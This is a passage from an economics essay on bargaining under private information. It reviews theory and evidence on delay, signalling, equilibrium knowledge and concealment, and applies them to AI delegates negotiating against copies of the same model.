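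The buyer's counteroffer isn't enough to identify the reservation price, because a $46 buyer would offer about $28, but a patient $57 buyer could wait the same five days and offer the same amount. Still, a seller who knew only that the rate was between 5% and 10% would have narrowed the reservation price from anywhere between $10 and $70 to a range of about $10. She wouldn't need to know how common each type of buyer is for this part of the calculation. She could also work out b from her own ask, because it is twice her $40 ask minus her $10.

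Running costs, such as an agent's hourly fee, add a second unknown. Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, analyses this case for a seller whose reservation price everyone knows. If each side also pays $1 a day to bargain, the rate is 10% and the other numbers stay the same, a five-day wait implies a reservation price of about $39 instead of $46. The fee makes waiting more expensive, so a buyer who waits five days must have even less to gain from a deal. Buyers with reservation prices below $30 leave at once because they would pay more in fees than they could gain.

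In the extreme case, the gain doesn't lose value with time, so the fee is the only cost of waiting. Waiting then costs every buyer the same, so single crossing fails. Cramton cites a 1986 result by Perry that talks in this case end after one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

*The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) shows that a seller's option to leave and sell elsewhere can make her worse off. The option limits how far a low-value buyer can signal his type by replying slowly, and high-value buyers then no longer always accept her offer immediately.

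As in the sealed-offer game, the parties might also be in a different equilibrium. Cramton says that his is one of a continuum and shows only one way rational traders may negotiate. Two copies of the same model may be more likely than two strangers to follow the same pattern, but this theory doesn't imply that the pattern would be Cramton's.

The discount rate in these examples is also very high. At an ordinary financial rate of 10% a year, the $40 buyer would have to wait seven years. A delay of a few days is a convincing signal only if the deal loses value quickly, perhaps because the buyer needs the bicycle this weekend. Cramton calculates that, at 10% a year, faster communication changes the payoffs by less than 0.1%, whether offers can come every day, every hour or every minute.

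### Delay in real negotiations

Some evidence from real negotiations fits this account. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used eBay records from 2012 and 2013, as Freyberger and Larsen did. Their data include 7.5 million first counteroffers by sellers and 1.9 million by buyers. Offers expired after 48 hours, and half of the counteroffers came within about an hour and a half.

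Simply comparing slow and fast bargainers could mislead, because unrecorded differences between items, which were also a problem for Freyberger and Larsen, might affect both how long a seller takes and how the buyer responds. Fong and Waisman therefore used the time the same person had taken in an earlier negotiation, with someone else and over a different item, to isolate the part of the delay unrelated to the current item or opponent.

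When a seller took twice as long to make a counteroffer, the buyer was 1.7 percentage points less likely to counter and 1.9 points more likely to decline. The chance of a sale fell by 1.3 points. When a buyer took twice as long, the seller was 2.1 points less likely to counter and 1.3 points more likely to accept. Fong and Waisman argue that these results are consistent with Cramton's model, in which someone who waits has little to gain and is unlikely to concede much more. Long delays had less effect if the original offer had arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the other person was probably asleep.

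The data didn't include reservation prices, but sellers' list prices and buyers' first offers were rough substitutes. Sellers who listed items at high prices compared with similar goods took longer to respond, and so did buyers who made low first offers. Cramton's model predicts both patterns.

The effects are small, though. Doubling the seller's delay raised the final price by only 74 cents, and doubling the buyer's delay had no detectable effect. Nearly 14% of successful negotiations took three or more offers, while Cramton's equilibrium allows at most two. Fong and Waisman also say they can't tell whether people delayed on purpose, or whether a delay signalled a reservation price or just patience. People may have private deadlines, and in other bargaining models a bargainer holds out because of doubt about what the other side knows.

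Earlier evidence is mixed. Fong and Waisman describe research by Ambrus and colleagues, who studied thousands of captives ransomed from Barbary pirates in Algiers between 1575 and 1692 and found that delay lowered the ransom. But they report that a laboratory test by Srivastava in 2001 rejected the signalling mechanism in the models of Admati and Perry and of Cramton.

### When a slow answer means a high reservation price

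People also take longer when a decision is hard, which can reverse the inference. Suppose a seller asks $30. A buyer who values the good at $35 gives up only a $5 gain by refusing and can do so quickly. A buyer who values it at $50 gives up a $20 gain in the hope of a lower price, and may hesitate. A slow refusal then suggests a high reservation price, whereas in Cramton's equilibrium a long wait before a counteroffer signals a low one.

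Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested this in the laboratory with 156 people. Each buyer received a random value from 0 to 100 for a voucher that was worth nothing to the seller. The seller named a price, and if the buyer refused it, the seller could name one more, with both sides' gains cut by 20%. Buyers had 11 seconds to decide, and the software announced every decision when the 11 seconds were up, so a quick answer saved no time. In some rounds, the seller could see when the buyer decided, but not yet what the decision was.

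Buyers refused more slowly when they had higher values or faced lower prices. In one experiment, 66 subjects saw each buyer's response time as they responded as sellers to earlier refusals, and 57 of them tended to ask slower buyers for higher prices. They earned an average of 14.1 units per refusal, compared with 11.6 when the subjects had bargained without seeing response times.

In the other experiment, sellers who could see buyers' response times from the start made little use of them. Subjects who first bargained without this information did use it once they had it, and buyers in those later rounds answered faster. Their response times still reflected their values, though. Hurrying also leads people to make more mistakes.

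Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found a similar pattern in 1.02 million eBay exchanges. As buyers' first offers rose from nothing to 70% of the list price, the median time sellers took to refuse rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. Sellers who refused a first offer slowly were also more likely to accept the buyer's second offer.

To check that the offers themselves caused the difference, the researchers posed as buyers and made 3,586 offers on trading cards. Sellers again accepted better offers faster. They also refused better offers more slowly, by about as much as in the larger data set, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

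These averages are a poor guide to any particular seller. Of the 1,127 sellers with enough data to analyse individually, only 53% took longer to refuse better offers, close to the 50% expected by chance. Real buyers also don't seem to use the information. Cotet and colleagues expected a slow refusal to encourage a buyer to try again, but buyers were more likely to come back after a fast one.

The meaning of a delay also depends on whether the seller refuses or makes a counteroffer. In the same eBay data, sellers took longer to refuse a high offer than a low one, but longer to counter a low offer than a high one. A slow refusal therefore suggests that the offer was close to acceptable, while a slow counteroffer suggests that it was far from acceptable. The pattern for counteroffers disappeared in the trading-card experiment.

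### Chosen waiting and computing time

An AI delegate can be slow for the same two reasons. It can choose to wait, or it can take longer to compute its answer.

The delegate loses nothing by choosing to wait, but its principal gets the bicycle a week later. If the delegate takes that delay into account, the single-crossing property applies to the principal's gain, and a long wait can be as credible as a human buyer's. The other side still has to know the principal's discount rate, which it can't learn just from running the same model.

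If the instructions don't mention the cost of delay, the buyer's delegate has to guess it. This could make the instructed limit easier to infer from the wait, because the seller's delegate might make the same guess, even if it is wrong about the buyer. In the earlier example, both delegates might assume a rate of 10% a day when the buyer's true rate is 5%. The buyer's delegate would then wait as if the rate were 10%, so the seller's delegate would get the right limit by using 10% in the formula.

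Some delegates can't choose to wait, because they run only when a message arrives and answer straight away. They can still prolong the talks by refusing offers, but a round that takes ten seconds costs the principal almost nothing. For the $60 buyer to prove his type at a discount rate of 5% a day, his delegate would have to keep refusing offers for seven days, or about 60,000 rounds. A platform could make shorter delays credible by reducing the surplus after every round, as Konovalov and Krajbich did after the first refusal.

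Computing time depends on how much text the model generates before it answers, whether it uses other software, and how busy the servers are. An extra minute of computing costs about the same whether the buyer's limit is $60 or $90. This delay therefore isn't a costly signal of a low limit, because a delegate with a $90 limit could cheaply imitate the timing of one with a $60 limit.

But computing time could still reveal a limit by accident, as human response times do. Suppose the buyer's delegate refuses to pay $70, and the seller's delegate then assigns equal probability to limits of $60 and $90. Suppose also that the model reasons at length before 60% of its refusals when its limit is $90, but before only 20% when its limit is $60. A slow refusal would then raise the probability of a $90 limit to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. That is above the 57% at which a final demand of $90 becomes better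 than one of $60.

The human results can't show whether models also reason longer in such cases, so this has to be tested. A delegate facing a twin could time its own model's refusals at each limit, much as it might tally opening offers. It would also need to match the other side's settings for how much the model reasons. Even then, it would normally see only when the reply arrived, which also depends on the servers and the network. Variation in those delays could easily hide an extra two seconds of reasoning.

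The seller's delegate also has to know why the buyer's delegate delayed. If the buyer's delegate spends a long time deciding whether to refuse $70, its limit may be high. If it decides at once but holds back its counteroffer for five days, its limit is probably low. A timestamp alone may not distinguish the two, especially when the delay is a few minutes.

A principal can avoid revealing its limit through computing time by having its software hold every reply and send it after a fixed interval, much as the laboratory software announced every decision after 11 seconds. If the interval is longer than the slowest computation, the counterpart learns nothing from the time a reply takes. The delegate can still signal with a longer wait by letting several intervals pass before it answers.

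## What bargaining theory already assumes about knowing the other side's strategy

In the examples so far, the seller knew how a buyer turns a reservation price into a bid, a refusal or a wait. She has this knowledge by definition in the equilibrium models of Chatterjee and Samuelson and of Cramton, because in an equilibrium each side responds as well as it can to the other's actual strategy. So there is reason to doubt that the seller's delegate could learn anything new from running the same AI model as the buyer's delegate.

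### Why a twin might add nothing

The argument has five steps:

1. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of each player best-responds to the strategy the other player actually follows.

2. To choose a best response to an offer, a player has to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using that strategy.

3. The player's posterior therefore already contains everything the offer can show about the other side's reservation price.

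4. Learning that the counterpart is a twin tells the player something about the counterpart's strategy. It says nothing directly about the reservation price, which comes from the principal.

5. So a player in equilibrium who learns that it faces a twin keeps the same posterior and makes the same offers.

In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game, a seller with a reservation price of $20 asks $38.33. If she learns that the buyer's delegate runs the same model as hers, tests the model in the buyer's role, and finds that it bids two-thirds of its limit plus $8.33, she still asks $38.33 because she had already assumed this strategy.

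Step 4 has a small gap. If wealthy buyers tend to pay for an expensive model, a buyer's use of that model suggests a high reservation price. But this is ordinary evidence about the buyer, like an expensive watch, and a seller whose delegate ran a different model could draw the same inference.

Step 1 is more doubtful because it assumes that the players know each other's strategies, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how they learned them.

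### What two players have to know

A seller who doesn't know the buyer's reservation price may also have to consider what the buyer thinks she believes about it, what he thinks she believes about his beliefs, and so on. John Harsanyi handled this chain of beliefs in 1967–68 by putting everything private about a player into a single type. A type specifies the player's payoffs and the probability the player gives to each type of the other player, and together these generate the whole chain.

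For example, suppose the bicycle buyer has a reservation price of either $90 or $60. One type of seller is certain that it is $90, and another thinks the two prices are equally likely. If a $90 buyer thinks he is equally likely to face either type, he also has a belief about the seller's belief, because he thinks there is a 50% chance that she is certain of his price. The same framework covers a delegate that doesn't know whether its counterpart runs the same model, with some types of counterpart that do and some that don't.

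In Harsanyi's framework, a player's type doesn't determine the player's action, so an equilibrium has to supply the strategy. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) include the action in the type and ask what players must know, in the sense of assigning it probability 1, for their choices to be in equilibrium.

Two players' choices are in equilibrium if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs, and knows what the other has chosen. This follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium, since a rational player who knows the other's choice picks a best response to it. Neither has to know that the other is rational, or that the other knows anything. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players are in equilibrium and each is sure what the other will do, although one of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational.

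In bargaining with private reservation prices, each player chooses a whole offer policy. The seller's payoff is an average over the reservation prices the buyer might have, so to know her own payoffs she must have the right probabilities for those prices. If both sides have the right probabilities for each other's reservation prices, the result carries over, so when each delegate knows the other's policy and responds as well as it can, the policies form a Bayesian equilibrium.

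Often a player can only assign probabilities to what the other will do, which Aumann and Brandenburger call a conjecture. Two players' conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows both sides' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. The buyer then expects the seller to choose only actions that are best for her given her conjecture about him, and the seller expects the same of the buyer. According to Aumann and Brandenburger, examples show that none of these conditions can be dropped. Common knowledge is needed only with three or more players.

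Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how one person could know another's conjecture with the example of a car buyer who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and who has seen them too. She then knows what he expects of her, even if he has no idea that she knows. They caution against making too much of the example, but it shows that such knowledge needs a source. A shared model is another possible source, because a delegate could ask its own model what it would expect from the other side.

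Bargaining models usually also assume that both sides know how likely each possible valuation is. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2002), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, ask why a buyer should know the seller's beliefs about his valuation when the seller doesn't know the valuation itself. One answer is that both come from a large population whose values are on public record. Running the same model wouldn't give two negotiators that record, although they might make the same guess about what it contains.

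### Knowing the strategy without knowing the type

A player's strategy is what they would do at each possible reservation price, and their type is the reservation price they actually have. A seller can know the buyer's strategy without knowing his type. In the linear equilibrium, she knows exactly how the buyer's bid depends on his reservation price, but until he bids she thinks every reservation price from $0 to $100 is equally likely.

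A delegate could wrongly reason that because its twin thinks as it does, the twin's principal must value the bicycle about as much as its own principal does. *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade* analyses people who make a similar mistake by exaggerating how much others' tastes resemble their own. In a sealed-offer game, such sellers ask for less than they rationally should, and such buyers bid more than they should. This is probably because a seller who would accept a low price assumes the buyer doesn't value the bicycle much either, while a buyer who values it highly assumes the seller does too.

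Their offers therefore cross more often, and they miss fewer worthwhile deals. Delegates that made this mistake would be worse at guessing each other's limits but might trade more.

### When the game has several equilibria

Even if both sides are certain to play an equilibrium, a seller may not know which one. In the sealed-offer game, the best ask for a seller with a reservation price of $30 is $45 if the buyer follows the linear rule, but $60 if he follows the single-price strategy and bids either $60 or nothing. The table shows her average gain from each ask.

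| Seller's ask | Buyer bids by the linear rule | Buyer bids $60 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | $10.13 | $9.00 |
| $60 | $7.59 | $12.00 |

If she thinks the two strategies are equally likely, her best asking price is about $54, which gains her $10.01 on average. If she could find out beforehand which one the buyer was using, she would average $11.06. So a seller's delegate that learned this by testing its own model would gain about a dollar more on average.

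The five-step argument doesn't rule this out, because it starts with players who already know which equilibrium they are in. But testing the model helps only if the model consistently follows one rule. If it follows the linear rule in half of its trials and bids $60 or nothing in the other half, the seller is back to asking $54.

Two bargainers could know all of each other's preferences and still not know which equilibrium they are playing. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a proposer who makes offers until a deadline. If the respondent remembers everything, the proposer always makes her preferred offer, and he accepts the first one he receives. If he is absent-minded and may not notice that the deadline is close, this remains an equilibrium, but his absent-mindedness adds another in which she always makes a different offer.

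### When the policies are not in equilibrium

A seller can't work out the buyer's policy from equilibrium theory if the buyer's delegate doesn't follow an equilibrium policy, and language models often don't. Suppose the delegate bids half its limit in the sealed-offer game, so its bids are spread evenly from $0 to $50. A seller with a reservation price of $20 who expects the delegate to follow the linear rule asks $38.33 and gains $4.96 on average. If she knew the delegate was bidding half its limit, she would ask $30 and gain $6 on average.

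A twin is most clearly useful in a case like this. The seller's delegate couldn't deduce from game theory alone that the buyer's delegate halves its limit, but it could find out by watching many buyers that run the model, or by running the model itself.

A bargainer can still guarantee itself a share of the surplus without knowing the other side's strategy. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* assumes only that the players know each other to be rational. Each player announces a demand and has some chance of being committed to it. A player can guarantee itself a share that is large relative to its chance of being committed by demanding a certain share of the surplus plus compensation for any delay.

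Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, shows that not knowing the other side's strategy can delay agreement even if both sides know each other's payoffs and possible moves. In her model, bargainers correctly predict each other's play until one of them makes a surprise move, and they explain each other's moves as rational for as long as they can. The delay comes from what she calls second-order optimism. A bargainer may hold back a good early offer for fear of making the other side more optimistic about what it could get by waiting.

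In a supplement to the paper, Friedenberg explains why this matters for long relationships, such as those between unions and employers. The two sides have often had years to learn each other's preferences, so private reservation prices are a poor explanation for failed talks.

Friedenberg also finds a limit to the result when there are only three rounds. Suppose two bargainers take turns proposing how to divide $70, and the money loses a fifth of its value with each round of waiting. Whoever proposes in the third round could take everything. In the second round, the other bargainer must therefore offer 80% and can keep 20%. In the first round, the opening proposer must offer 80% of that 20%, or $11.20, and can keep $58.80. Friedenberg proves that the bargainers agree on this split at once if they can hold a rich enough range of beliefs about each other. So a delay in three-round talks depends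 partly on the bargainers having a more restricted range of beliefs. She doesn't know whether a belief structure as rich as the proof requires exists.

The doubt about the other side's strategy concerns only how it would respond to surprise moves. Records of past talks can't settle this, because they contain no replies to offers that nobody made. When both sides run the same model, an AI negotiator could make the surprise offer to a copy of its own model and see how it responds. A shared model might therefore bring a quicker agreement without revealing anyone's reservation price.

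### Sellers who ignore what an offer reveals

Step 2 of the argument assumes that players draw the right conclusions from behaviour. Eyster and Rabin's theory of cursed equilibrium, published in 2005, weakens this assumption. A cursed player correctly predicts how often the other side will make each offer but underestimates how much the offers depend on the other side's type.

A number from 0 to 1, χ, measures the error. The player acts as if, with probability χ, the other side ignores its type and follows the average policy. When χ is 0 the player makes no error, and when χ is 1 the player sees no connection between offers and types.

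Eyster and Rabin defined the idea for games in which everyone moves at once, but it can also be applied to the bicycle example. A $90 buyer opens at $50 with probability 80% and a $60 buyer with probability 20%, so half of all buyers open at $50. A seller with χ at 0.5 believes these probabilities are 65% and 35%, each halfway between the true figure and the 50% average. After a $50 opening, she therefore puts the chance of a $90 buyer at 65% instead of 80%. In general, she puts it at 0.8 − 0.3χ. Once χ exceeds about 0.76, that chance falls below the 57% needed to make demanding $90 worthwhile, so she asks $60 whatever the buyer does.

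This seller already knows how buyers behave overall, so more information about that won't help her. A tally of her own model's openings might, because she would have to record the results for a $90 limit and a $60 limit separately, which would make the difference hard to miss. But a delegate can have every fact it needs for inversion and still fail to do it.

### Who knows that the delegates are twins

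Suppose one in five buyers' delegates on a platform runs the same model as the seller's delegate. This model follows the opening policy from the bicycle example, while the other buyers' delegates open at $50 half the time, whatever their limit. The seller's delegate has these figures, assigns equal probability to the two limits, and meets a buyer's delegate that happens to run the same model.

If neither delegate knows that the other is a twin, a $50 opening raises the seller's estimate of the chance that the buyer's limit is $90 to only 56%. That is just under the 57% threshold, so her delegate asks $60.

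If only the seller's delegate knows, its estimate rises to 80% and it asks for $90. On average, the seller gains $8 and the buyer loses $12. The other $4 is lost because some buyers with a $60 limit also open at $50 and can't pay $90. If only the buyer's delegate knows, it can predict that the seller will ask for $60 after either opening, so it has no reason to disguise its limit.

Now suppose both delegates know they run the same model, but each believes the other doesn't know. The seller's delegate again asks $90 after a $50 opening. The buyer's delegate expected $60, because it worked out what it would ask as a seller unaware that the buyer ran the same model. It therefore predicted the wrong policy even though it knew which model it was facing.

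If it is common knowledge that the delegates are twins, the buyer's delegate expects a $50 opening to bring a $90 demand. If its limit is $90, it would therefore rather open at $40, so the old figures of eight in ten and two in ten no longer describe its behaviour. Both delegates then need new policies. If those policies form an equilibrium, the five-step argument applies again, because each delegate already responds to the other's actual policy.

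Aumann and Brandenburger's result shows that an equilibrium between the two delegates doesn't require common knowledge. Each delegate only has to know the policy the other follows. But if that policy depends on what the other delegate believes about its opponent, a delegate can't know the policy just by recognising the model.

### How doubt about the seller's knowledge causes delay

A buyer's delegate may also suspect, without being sure, that the seller's delegate has worked out the buyer's limit. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005) show that such doubt can delay a deal even when both sides know there is a surplus.

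In the bicycle version of their model, everyone knows that the seller would accept as little as $20. The buyer's reservation price is either $90 or $60, so the surplus is $70 or $40. Each round, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. An informed seller knows that the buyer's reservation price is $90, while an uninformed seller thinks $90 and $60 are equally likely. A $90 buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, and a $60 buyer knows that she is uninformed.

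The seller and the $90 buyer would trade at once if the buyer had no doubt about whether she was informed. If everyone knew that she was informed, she would ask $90 and get it. If everyone knew that she was uninformed, she would ask $60. She couldn't do better by starting high and coming down, because a $90 buyer would expect the lower price and wait for it. Economists call this the Coase property. If a seller can't commit to a price and can make offers in quick succession, her price soon falls to the lowest reservation price a buyer might have.

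To see why doubt changes this, suppose that it didn't, and that the parties always agreed almost immediately. There are three equally likely situations: an informed seller with a $90 buyer, an uninformed seller with a $90 buyer, and an uninformed seller with a $60 buyer. The surpluses are $70, $70 and $40, or $180 in total. But the parties could insist on more than that:

- The informed seller can get nearly $70, for a reason explained below.

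- The uninformed seller can copy the informed seller's prices for a short time and then ask $60 if the buyer keeps refusing. That gets her nearly $70 from the $90 buyer and nearly $40 from the $60 buyer, or $110 over the two situations.

- The $90 buyer can behave like a $60 buyer for a short time. If the seller is uninformed, he soon gets the bicycle for $60 and gains $30.

These add up to about $210, which is impossible. The parties can't always agree almost immediately, however quickly the seller can make offers.

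The informed seller can get nearly $70 because she can waste time to prove that she is informed. Suppose she expected to gain only $50. An uninformed seller who copied her would then average about $45, which is $50 from a $90 buyer and $40 from a $60 buyer. Now suppose the informed seller asks an absurd $200 until the delay has cut the value of any later gain by slightly more than 18%. An uninformed seller would never do this, because the most she could hope for afterwards is an average of $55, which would be worth less than $45 after the delay. The buyer should therefore conclude that the seller is informed and pay $90. Her $70 gain is then worth about $57, which is more than the $50 she expected. The same reasoning rules out any expected gain well below $70.

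This proof makes two assumptions about beliefs. First, the buyer does not attribute an unexpected price to a type of seller who could never benefit from it if another type could. Second, once the buyer is sure which type he faces, bargaining continues as if everyone had known the seller's type from the start. If he instead took every unexpected price as a sign that the seller was uninformed, there would also be equilibria without delay.

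Feinberg and Skrzypacz construct an equilibrium in which both sides bluff during the delay. The informed seller raises her price towards $90 after each refusal. The uninformed seller sometimes copies her and sometimes asks $60, while the $90 buyer sometimes accepts the high price and sometimes refuses it as a $60 buyer would. Each high price makes the buyer more confident that the seller is informed, and each refusal makes an uninformed seller more confident that she faces a $60 buyer.

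The bluff doesn't need to work often. Suppose each round of waiting reduces a gain's value by a tenth, and the uninformed seller is considering a price of $83. She would gain $63 if the buyer accepted. If he refused, she could ask $60 next round, for a gain worth $36 now. Asking $60 immediately would gain her $40. She is therefore willing to bluff if the chance of acceptance is at least 4/27, or about 15%.

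A delegate that might be facing a twin is in much the same position as this buyer, because it doesn't know whether the other side can infer its limit. But the delay occurs only if the seller might be completely certain that the buyer has $90. Feinberg and Skrzypacz prove that if even the most optimistic seller has a little doubt, even just 1%, the delay vanishes as offers become more frequent. Such a seller would still lower her price quickly if the buyer kept refusing, so she has little to gain by proving how optimistic she is.

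A random offer policy usually leaves some doubt about the buyer's limit. In the bicycle example, a $50 opening makes the seller's delegate 80% sure that the limit is $90. A buyer's delegate that anticipated this inference would have no reason to expect the delay that Feinberg and Skrzypacz describe. It would have a reason if some openings came only from buyers with a $90 limit, because those openings would remove the doubt.

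### Bargainers who think they are easier to read than they are

The buyer in Feinberg and Skrzypacz's model knows the probability that the seller is informed. Madarász (2021), in *Bargaining under the illusion of transparency*, studies a buyer who overestimates the chance that his private information will leak to the seller. This is an example of a more general mistake that Madarász (2013) describes in *Projection Equilibrium*, in which people wrongly think that others can act on their private information.

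The buyer's mistaken belief that information might leak benefits the seller. She earns more by letting him name his price first than by posting a price. If she makes the offers, being less able to commit to a price can help her, whereas under the Coase property it would hurt. As offers become very frequent, the two sides haggle quickly and she gets the whole surplus, provided the imagined leaks don't become too slow relative to the offers. If the information really might leak and both sides agree on the chance, bargaining is slow and amounts to waiting.

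Madarász's earlier discussion paper claimed that any amount of this error completely reverses the usual Coase result. The published paper claims only a partial reversal and says that its predictions are consistent with experimental evidence.

A delegate could easily make this mistake after learning that it faces a twin. Suppose the buyer's delegate has a $90 limit and can make one final offer. It thinks a seller who doesn't know the limit would accept $55, and a seller who does would hold out for $80. Either seller would accept $80, which gains the buyer $10. Offering $55 gains $35 if the seller doesn't know the limit and nothing if the seller does, so $55 is the better offer unless the chance that the seller knows is above 71%. If the delegate takes "same model" to mean that its twin almost certainly knows the limit, it offers $80. If the true chance is only 10%, offering $55 would have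 gained $31.50 on average, so the delegate gives up an average of $21.50 by offering $80.

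## How offer policies change when they expect to be read

If a buyer's delegate expects the seller's delegate to infer the buyer's reservation price from its offers, it has reason to make different offers. The seller's delegate then has to interpret the new offers, which may give the buyer's delegate a reason to change them again.

### Why the richer buyer hides

Suppose a seller has a spare concert ticket that is worth nothing to her. The buyer's reservation price is either $100 or $60. He makes an opening offer, and she answers with one final demand, which he accepts if it is no higher than his reservation price.

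Suppose a buyer who will pay up to $100 opens at $50, and one who will pay up to $60 opens at $40. A seller who knows this policy demands $100 after the higher opening and $60 after the lower one, so neither buyer gains anything. But the $100 buyer could gain $40 by opening at $40 and paying $60, so the policy isn't part of an equilibrium. The same is true of any policy in which the two buyers always open differently, because the $100 buyer could gain $40 by copying the other's opening.

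If both buyers instead open at $40, the seller learns nothing from the offer and faces the same kind of choice as with the bicycle. A demand of $60 always earns $60, while a demand of $100 earns $100 × q on average, where q is the probability of a $100 buyer. She therefore demands $60 if q is below 0.6 and $100 if it is above. In the first case, the $100 buyer pays $40 less than his limit. In the second, hiding his limit doesn't help him, and a $60 buyer doesn't get a ticket.

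The two types of buyer can behave somewhat differently. If they are equally likely, a $100 buyer could open at $50 60% of the time and a $60 buyer 40% of the time, with both opening at $40 otherwise. A $50 opening would then raise the chance of a $100 buyer to exactly 60%, and at that point the seller gains nothing by switching to the higher demand. If she keeps demanding $60, nobody has a reason to change. In any equilibrium of this game, openings can reveal something about the buyer, but never enough to change what the seller does.

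The richer buyer can easily copy a poorer buyer's low opening here because he loses nothing by doing so. In the sealed-offer game, a lower bid would lose him some deals, and the seller has no later move in which to use what his bid reveals. Delay can also remain informative when buyers know the seller is reading it, because the richer buyer loses more by waiting.

### A regress and its fixed point

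An AI negotiator that uses its own policy to infer a reservation price from the offers of a counterpart running the same model has to allow for the counterpart doing the same, and for the counterpart allowing for that. This reasoning might seem endless.

A small change to the ticket game shows the problem. Let the seller accept the opening offer if she likes it. If she makes a demand instead, the delay takes a tenth off both sides' gains. Four buyers in five have $100. A seller who knew that she faced a $100 buyer could get $100 after the delay, which is worth $90 to her now, so she would accept an offer of $90. From a known $60 buyer she would accept $54. The delegates might reason as follows:

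1. The buyers open at $90 and $54, according to their limits, and the seller accepts both offers.

2. The $100 buyer sees that he could pay $54, so he opens at $54 too.

3. The seller sees that four in five of the $54 offers now come from $100 buyers. She refuses them and demands $100, which is worth $72 to her on average after the delay.

4. The $100 buyer sees that opening at $54 now gains him nothing. He goes back to $90 and keeps $10.

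5. Only $60 buyers now open at $54, so the seller accepts that offer again, and the reasoning is back where it started.

Thinking further ahead doesn't help, because the cycle never ends. Two copies that stop at the same depth can also misjudge each other if each assumes the other stops one step earlier. The seller's copy might accept $54 because it expects honest openings, while the buyer's copy is already at step 2.

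The solution is to find a pair of policies that both sides would keep after working out what the other is doing. Such a pair is called a fixed point. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is also a Bayesian equilibrium. John Nash's 1950 theorem implies that a game with finitely many types and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided the policies can be random.

In this version of the ticket game, a $100 buyer's opening offer has to be random. Suppose a $100 buyer opens at $54 three times in eight and at $90 otherwise, while a $60 buyer always opens at $54. If 80 of every 100 buyers have $100 and 20 have $60, then 30 of the $100 buyers and all 20 of the $60 buyers open at $54, so a $54 offer has a 60% chance of coming from a $100 buyer. Demanding $100 in response is worth 0.6 × $100 × 0.9, or $54, the same as the seller would get by accepting.

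Since the seller is indifferent between accepting $54 and demanding $100, she can accept with probability 5/23 and demand $100 otherwise. The $100 buyer gains $46 if she accepts, so opening at $54 gains him $10 on average, the same as opening at $90. If the seller takes any other offer below $90 as a sign of a $100 buyer, neither delegate can do better by changing its policy, even if it knows the other's policy exactly, including the probabilities.

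The seller earns $72 on average, the same as if she ignored the openings and always demanded $100. Honest openings would have earned her $82.80. So in this equilibrium she gains nothing from knowing exactly how the buyer disguises himself. The $60 buyers suffer too, because the seller rejects their offer almost four times in five and then asks for more than they can pay.

Other games have fixed points that reveal more. In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game, every offer that could lead to a deal reveals the reservation price behind it. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information: An Infinite-Horizon Model with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, found a partly revealing equilibrium in a model where both reservation prices are private but only the seller makes offers. In each round, sellers with low reservation prices ask prices that rise with their reservation price, so the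 buyer can work out the exact figure from the price asked. Sellers with high reservation prices all ask more than any buyer will pay, so the buyer can't tell them apart until a later round.

The schedule has to be the seller's best choice given that the buyer will use it to work out her reservation price from her offer. A seller with a low reservation price could pass for one with a higher price by asking more, but she would then probably sell later, and she has the most to lose from waiting. The more sellers lose from delay, the more they reveal in each round.

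Real bargainers may not reach a fixed point. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, replaces equilibrium with a model in which traders reason through only a limited number of steps. He finds that if nobody can observe how many steps a trader takes, only trading rules that post a price at random still give traders a reason to be honest. An AI negotiator facing a copy of its own model might have an advantage, because it could test how many steps that model takes.

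### What concealment costs

A delegate can partly hide its reservation price by rounding its offers. In the linear equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of his reservation price plus $8.33. If his delegate rounds this down to a multiple of $10, the seller can infer from a bid of $50 only that the unrounded bid was between $50 and $60, which puts the buyer's reservation price between $62.50 and $77.50. The width of this interval is the rounding step divided by the slope of the bidding policy, or $10 ÷ (2/3) = $15. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding down to tenths leaves an interval of 0.15.

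Rounding can also stop offers from crossing, for example when the seller's delegate rounds its asks up by the same step, both sides otherwise keep to the linear rules, and reservation prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100.

| Rounding step | Width of the interval left | Share of pairs that trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 28% |
| $10 | $15 | 23% |
| $20 | $30 | 19% |

With a $10 step, each deal lost to rounding would have created a surplus of $25 to $40. These figures don't describe an equilibrium, because the delegates would have reason to adjust once they knew about the rounding. But a very coarse policy also loses trades in equilibrium. In the single-price equilibrium at $50, a quarter of pairs trade, and the average surplus over all pairs is $12.50, compared with $14.06 in the linear equilibrium.

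A seller may not gain much from hiding her reservation price in this way. Cramton considered step policies, in which sellers with similar reservation prices ask the same price. In a two-period version of his model, even the best of these policies typically raised the seller's payoff, averaged over all her possible reservation prices, by no more than a tenth of one percent.

### The limit that private information sets on trade

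Better bargaining rules can't eliminate these losses. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller with independent, private reservation prices. Each price could be anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap, so the parties can't be sure that there is a surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if both sides are free to walk away, both follow equilibrium strategies, and no outsider subsidises them, then no bargaining procedure can bring about every deal that would create a surplus.

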